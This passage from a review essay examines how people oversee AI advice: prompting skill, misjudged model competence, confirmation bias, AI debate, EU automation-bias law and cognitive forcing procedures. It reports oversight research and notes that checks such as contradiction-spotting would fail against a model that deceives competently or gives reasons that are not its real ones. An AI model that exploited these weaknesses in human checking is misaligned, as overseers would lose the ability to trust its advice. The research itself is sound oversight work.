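Three questions are too few to measure one person's solo ability well, so the method pulls each estimate towards the average, and the results describe the group rather than individuals. A version with separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted answers better than a version with a single ability. The correlation between the two abilities was only 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, which made their solo ability easier to measure. People who do best alone are likely to do well with AI, but the two rankings differ.

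### What perspective-taking predicted

The experiment measured perspective-taking by having GPT-4.1 score people's messages to the AI from 0 to 5 for signs of it, rather than by testing the people. Messages scored higher if the writer told the AI what they already knew, asked it to justify an answer or questioned whether it was right. Even greetings and thanks counted. To check the scores, 32 people rated 120 of the conversations. GPT-4.1's scores agreed moderately well with their average ratings, but individual raters hardly agreed with one another (0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement), so perspective-taking is evidently hard to recognise in a short chat.

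People with higher perspective-taking scores did better with AI, and the link was stronger than when they worked alone. The two links differed by 0.65 on the ability scale for each unit of perspective-taking (95% interval 0.02 to 1.26), which is enough to raise a 50% chance of a right answer to about 66%. The interval only just excludes zero, and it included zero under some of the other statistical assumptions the researchers tried. A narrower scoring scheme, which ignored things like greetings, gave a clearer difference.

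The abstract's claim that people who are better at inferring what the AI knows are "no better at solving problems when working alone" is too strong. The estimate for people working alone was 0.40, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.99, which is compatible with either no effect or a large one. The scores for this skill also came only from messages in the AI half of the experiment. Anything that affected people during that half, such as tiredness, could make the scores correlate more strongly with their results there than with their earlier solo answers.

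Perspective-taking also varied from question to question. When a person's messages showed more of it than usual, the AI's responses tended to be better, though this link was only about a third as strong as the one found by comparing different people (0.09 against 0.27). This link makes experience with AI a less likely explanation, because experience hardly changes between questions. However, GPT-4.1 rated both the messages and the responses, and a person can receive a highly rated response and still answer incorrectly.

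Christoph Riedl suggests in Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?* that people who consider what the AI doesn't know write better requests and so get better answers, which help them solve the problem. Some participants asked for help with "this question" without including the question. Others told the chatbot that they were bad at maths and wanted an explanation suitable for a 12-year-old.

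Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that the experiment can't establish that route, because a clear request may work well whether or not its writer thought about the AI's point of view. In the same analysis, responses were also better when people kept closer to the original wording of the question. Pasting in the whole question gives the AI what it needs but takes little insight into anybody's mind. Perspective-taking still predicted better responses after the researchers controlled for how closely people kept to the original wording.

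Other evidence suggests that social skills carry over to AI. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, had people lead groups of AI agents and groups of humans in solving problems. Skill at leading AI agents correlated strongly with skill at leading humans (0.81). Good leaders of both asked more questions and scored higher on social intelligence.

### Getting a good answer and catching a bad one

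A loan officer who receives a finished recommendation may have had no part in writing the request. The officer has to decide whether to accept the recommendation, and skill at writing requests doesn't necessarily help with that.

Riedl and Weidmann's data contain some evidence about this second task. Some participants gave their own answer before consulting the AI. When either the participant or the AI was right, but not both, people were 47 percentage points more likely to switch to a right answer from the AI than to abandon a right answer of their own. So they could tell right answers from wrong ones to a useful extent, although Riedl and Weidmann inferred whether the AI was right from its usual performance on the question, not from what it wrote in the chat. They do not report whether people with higher perspective-taking scores were better at this, which would be the most useful result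 for an overseer.

The perspective-taking score can't settle the question either, because users get credit for asking "could you be wrong?" whether or not the AI has made a mistake. Someone who challenges every answer could therefore score as well as someone who challenges only the wrong ones.

Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed an older experiment that was closer to the officer's situation. In it, 1,621 people classified reviews or solved logic problems, either alone or with advice from an AI system. Those with advice saw the AI's answer, confidence and explanation but could not ask it questions. Across the three tasks, they did 6 to 25 percentage points better than people working alone when the advice was right, and 11 to 14 points worse when it was wrong. They did worse on all 23 questions that the AI got wrong. The AI was a simple classifier, and nobody measured perspective-taking, but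 the results suggest that people who work well with AI in conversation may still struggle to judge a fixed recommendation.

People who do better with AI may still misjudge how well they did. ChatGPT users in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024) outscored an earlier group without AI but had trouble judging their own performance, according to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*. The readers of reasoning text had a similar problem, overestimating their scores on logic problems.

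A direct test would measure people's perspective-taking beforehand, then give them recommendations, some with planted errors. Researchers could then see whether the skill helped people tell faulty recommendations from sound ones or only changed how often they objected.

### Expecting a model to have a person's strengths

People also use what they know about other people to guess what an AI system can do. A manager who sees a new colleague handle a difficult mortgage will trust them with a simple one. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make such inferences about language models and how often they are wrong.

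The researchers asked people how likely an unnamed model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed people how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks. When the two questions were paired at random, people usually saw them as unrelated and kept their original estimate. The revisions people did make were predictable, and the researchers trained a small language model to predict when people would make them.

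Some reasonable inferences were wrong. For example, Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked the players' positions in one football puzzle but failed an almost identical one.

A more capable model can do more harm if it leads users to make such mistakes. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. A user who notices the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it makes no errors. If the same user sees the second model solve an advanced problem and gives it all their maths, it will get the elementary calculus wrong.

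To measure how well people's expectations matched eight real models, Vafa and colleagues scored each prediction as

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the predicted human estimate of its chance of being right. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and α sets how much the doubt counts. An α of 1 suits a user who would rely on a model that was more likely right than wrong, and an α of 99 suits one who would need to be 99% sure. The table gives results for four of the models, rescaled so that 1 is perfect.

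| Model | User needs 50% confidence | User needs 90% | User needs 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best when both kinds of mistake mattered equally and worst when wrong answers carried a very heavy penalty. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

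The reversal is weaker than it sounds. The scores in the last column hardly differ. They depend almost entirely on how much people would doubt wrong answers, and they imply that people would give a wrong answer a little over a 60% chance of being right, whichever model produced it. With only 500 sampled pairs of questions, chance might explain GPT-4's last place. A user who needed 99% confidence also wouldn't rely on a model they were only about 60% confident in. There is stronger evidence that people were too confident in all of these models' wrong answers after seeing a single example.

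Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, looked more closely at one such inference, that a model will struggle where people do. They gave 414 school maths problems to GPT-3.5, which did better than people overall (82% against 67%). Its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem, but participants expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard.

In another experiment, 117 people made 60 choices about whether a human or an AI should do a task. The AI was better at one type of task and the humans at the other. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both types, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". A humanlike appearance seems to have made it harder for people to learn the AI's strengths.

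The belief that misled these participants is sound folk psychology, since people who can do hard sums can nearly always do easy ones. Teaching participants more about people would not have corrected their mistake, because the mistake was applying this belief to a machine.

### Tests with newer models

The models in those experiments are now several generations old, and people have had time to get used to AI's odd mistakes. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts contained errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

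The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. People bid 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. Anthis and colleagues suggest that both patterns of error were easy to notice, which would mean that people can cope with an unhumanlike tool if it is predictable. But the researchers arranged the errors themselves, and the errors of real systems may not follow such clear patterns.

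In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 current models on questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. Across 19 kinds of question, models tended to do worse where people did better (a correlation of −0.64). People had most trouble with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models.

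Even a model that answered one question correctly could fail a very similar one, whereas a person who can count the mugs in one photograph can normally count them in the next. The questions came in sets of four close variants, and the researchers asked each model every question six times. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a set, it usually failed on just one variant and got the other three right every time.

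The researchers looked for questions that models got wrong, so the contrast with people may be weaker in everyday work. Even so, the best model was right 97.8% of the time. An overseer who assumed this model was right would seldom be mistaken, but the questions people find hard would be a poor guide to which answers to check.

### When to treat a model like a colleague

Thinking of an AI system as a person seems most useful when asking it for something. A loan officer who imagines briefing a new colleague will remember to include the applicant's file, explain the bank's rules and mention anything unusual about the case. This works because a language model, like the colleague, can't take into account what it hasn't been given, even if the two use information in completely different ways.

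The comparison is riskier when the officer uses it to work out what a system is good at or why it reached an answer. Readers who tried to trace a model's reasoning did little better than chance, perhaps because they looked for the sentence that would have mattered to a person. The officer can also misjudge a system's competence by assuming it resembles a person's. If a colleague calculates a complicated repayment schedule correctly, the officer can safely assume that they also read the applicant's income correctly from a scanned payslip. An AI system might get the schedule right and still misread the payslip, so the officer should check it.

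## Overseers' own motivated reasoning

Research on human reasoning applies to the person overseeing an AI system, even if it describes the system badly. A loan officer who learns about confirmation bias could watch for it in their own work, whether or not the AI system has the same bias.

Motivated reasoning depends on finding a respectable justification, and a language model can write one in seconds. An officer who disliked an applicant at the counter may read a well-argued recommendation to refuse and not check any further. An officer with no feelings about the applicant can also be biased by believing that the system is usually right.

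### Checking an answer one already believes

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who had that belief. They told participants that a language model was usually but not always right, then tested how well the participants judged its answers.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's own answer was right for three of the four. Participants answered and said how confident they were, questioned the model freely, and then answered again. Before the conversation, half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers.

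Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by copying its answers. Those who read arguments for both sides scored 73%, and the others scored 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. They also made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, with no detectable loss on the others, which suggests that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones and not just more suspicious. But that analysis was unplanned. A planned test compared how far people moved towards the model's right answers with how far they moved towards its wrong ones, and the arguments did not clearly widen that gap. The evidence for two-sided arguments is therefore about as uncertain here as it was for the exam problems.

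Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that makes consistent mistakes or deceives people competently.

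They also reanalysed a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. That may be partly because they talked longer about questions they found hard. The people working with the model may have done well overall just by answering the questions they knew and copying the model's answers to the rest. This takes no skill at judging an AI's answers, and it helps less as models come to know more of what people know.

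The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they saw an answer written by GPT-4, which was right three quarters of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. The list did not help, as people scored 73% with it and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert.

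After doing their own research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This was also true of a later wave of participants who earned $15 for each correct answer. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they confirmed any part of an answer. In one question, people had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4's answer began by translating the words that both options shared, so looking those words up would confirm part of the answer without showing which option was right. A loan officer who checks that an applicant did miss two payments could be falsely reassured in the same way.

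Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation, because the easiest evidence to find could also have misled an unbiased researcher. Ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers and averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, so a good researcher could apparently find most of the right answers. But two others scored only 50% and 58%, and ten people are too few to show whether seeing the AI's answers made people less accurate.

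Neither study taught participants about confirmation bias. The results show how people behave when they know an AI system can be wrong, but not whether they would do better if they also knew about their own bias.

### Judges with opinions of their own

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose 68 judges for their existing beliefs about COVID-19. Half held mainstream scientific views and half were sceptical of those views. The judges assessed factual claims, such as claims about how well different masks work.

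Judges first gave a verdict on a claim. Then they either watched two copies of GPT-4o debate it for three rounds or heard a single copy, the adviser, argue for one answer. The researchers assigned the adviser a side at random, so it was right about half the time. Judges could question the debaters or the adviser before giving a final verdict. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and the table shows how often judges were right.

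| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before adviser | After adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. The abstract's larger figure of 15.2 points for mainstream judges is the gap between their final accuracy with debate and with the adviser, and half of it comes from the adviser making them less accurate. The corresponding gap for sceptics was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

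The adviser harmed mainstream judges because they gave way too easily, not because they clung to their opinions. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues nonetheless write that disagreement often triggered resistance.

Judges' first answers did affect how they treated the adviser. The next table, calculated from the published results, counts a judge as accepting the adviser's answer if the judge's final verdict matched it.

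| | Adviser agreed with judge's first answer | Adviser disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (H) | 90% | 75% |
| Wrong advice accepted (F) | 81% | 51% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Threshold (c) | −1.07 | −0.34 |

Judges were much more lenient towards an adviser who agreed with them. They may also have been worse at telling that adviser's right answers from wrong ones, but that difference could be due to chance. Readers of AI reasoning about moral scenarios showed a similar pattern. Some leniency is reasonable, because an independent adviser's agreement is evidence that one's answer is right. But a loan officer who already leans towards refusing an application could easily accept a bad argument for refusing it.

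Debate seems to have improved judges' ability to discriminate, as well as changing their threshold. Across all the adviser sessions, d′ was about 0.67, which would have given an accuracy of about 63% even with the best possible threshold. Judges reached 70% after debates.

However, the comparison favours debate because the adviser was wrong so often. If the adviser had been right nine times in ten and judges had treated it the same way, they would have been about 79% accurate. By the same reasoning, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would have served them better than the debates did. Recchia and colleagues make a related criticism, that no published test they knew of had shown such a procedure helping human judges more than hearing a leading model argue for the answer it had chosen.

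The experiment may also be weak evidence about strong beliefs. Sceptical judges' first answers were almost as accurate as mainstream judges', so their views on COVID-19 may have had little bearing on these particular claims. Debate does not remove judges' other biases either. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that presentation style moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points among 369 judges.

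### Awareness in European law

European law already requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output (European Commission, *Article 14*). The law calls this tendency automation bias.

This requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Systems already in use by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs a loan system in autumn 2027 could therefore keep using it without the requirement ever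 applying.

The same regulation weakened a separate duty to educate staff about AI. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains, organisations previously had to take measures to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to support staff in developing that knowledge, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that requiring awareness of automation bias will achieve much. Suppliers may treat the requirement as a duty to display a notice. It is also hard to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind and a single bad decision rarely proves that somebody was biased. Suppliers also control only some of the causes of automation bias, which include tiredness, workload and the design of the system. A supplier can redesign the screen, for example, but only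 the bank can reduce the number of files an officer handles.

Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that Article 14 names only one bias, over-reliance on the system. A loan officer might instead distrust a system that is more accurate than a person, and a warning about over-reliance could make that distrust worse. They acknowledge that lawmakers may have preferred errors of distrust because these at least leave the decision with a human. But such errors can still do harm, as when an officer overrules a correct recommendation and refuses a loan to a creditworthy applicant.

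They propose interpreting the article as requiring measures that actually reduce automation bias, and having the technical standards that support the law refer to current research. This would allow measures that work without making anyone more aware of the bias.

Besides awareness, the article requires overseers to be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output and overrule it. Information about limitations may be more useful than a general reminder about bias. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes research in which telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them catch errors and rely on it more appropriately in three domains. It also reviews a study in which a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

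People tend to notice bias in others more readily than in themselves (the bias blind spot), which is another reason to doubt that reminders are enough. Training with practice and feedback takes far more effort than displaying a notice.

### Deciding before the AI does

A change of procedure can counter overseers' bias even if they never notice it. Doctors and pilots use checklists and planned pauses for this purpose, and psychologists call such procedures cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites medical studies in which they improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about errors in reasoning did. The paper then tests three such procedures on people receiving AI advice. One made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they asked.

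In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient in three quarters of the meals. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace, and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with a forcing procedure |
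|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing procedures reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. When the AI was right, people's accuracy, calculated from the averages, was about 72% with an explanation alone and about 67% with a forcing procedure. The gain when the AI was wrong was larger than this loss, but the AI was wrong on only a quarter of meals.

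If these percentages are used to estimate how often people accepted the AI's right answers, d′ (discrimination) rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 and c (strictness) from about −0.5 to −0.2. This rough estimate suggests that the procedures may have improved discrimination as well as making people stricter. The AI's wrong answers still did harm, because people who had no AI did much better on those meals. The three procedures did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

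Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing procedures failed to reduce the biasing effect of AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The procedures worked least well for people who do not enjoy thinking hard. Buçinca and colleagues had found a hint of the same problem. When the AI was wrong, people became better at spotting the ingredient to remove whether or not they enjoyed thinking hard, but only those who did became significantly better at the whole task, which also included choosing the best replacement.

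Deciding first probably helps only if the overseer can make a reasonable decision alone. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies gave an initial view before seeing the model's answer, yet they still deferred to it heavily. In the first study, their own answers were only slightly better than guesses, so they had little reason to defend them. A loan officer who knows how to assess a file has more reason to defend an initial decision.

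Deciding first can also backfire when the overseer and the AI make the same mistake. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, all the judges gave a verdict before hearing from the adviser, and they accepted 81% of its wrong answers when those answers matched their own. A manager could reduce this risk by asking the officer, before they see the AI's recommendation, to write down what evidence would change their mind, although none of these experiments tested that.

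Procedures also take more time than reminders. Waiting 30 seconds for each of forty files would add 20 minutes to an officer's day. Deciding first could take much longer, because the officer would have to assess every file in full, losing much of the time the AI was supposed to save. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. An officer who decides first has to solve the problem alone anyway, so checking the AI's answer no longer saves that effort.

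Buçinca and colleagues measured only small average differences in how people rated a system with and without a forcing procedure. On five-point scales, people rated the system's complexity at 2.95 with a forcing procedure and 2.64 without one. Ratings of how much they liked the system (3.62 with, 3.78 without) and trusted it (3.72 with, 3.91 without) did not differ significantly, and they found the task no harder. Forcing procedures still have a reputation for being unpopular, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the most effective ones as often frustrating or cumbersome for users.

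People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is the stronger evidence of a trade-off. The pattern may mean that effective procedures are unpleasant, or simply that people who trust a system accept more of its mistakes. Either way, a bank that chose the design its staff preferred could end up with the one with which they catch the fewest errors.

Deciding first can help an officer judge whether an AI system's refusal is right, but not whether the system's stated reasons are the real ones. To check the reasons as well, the bank could require officers to rerun a random tenth of applications with a different postcode. For forty files, that would mean four extra runs, and the checks would not depend on an officer being suspicious of a file.
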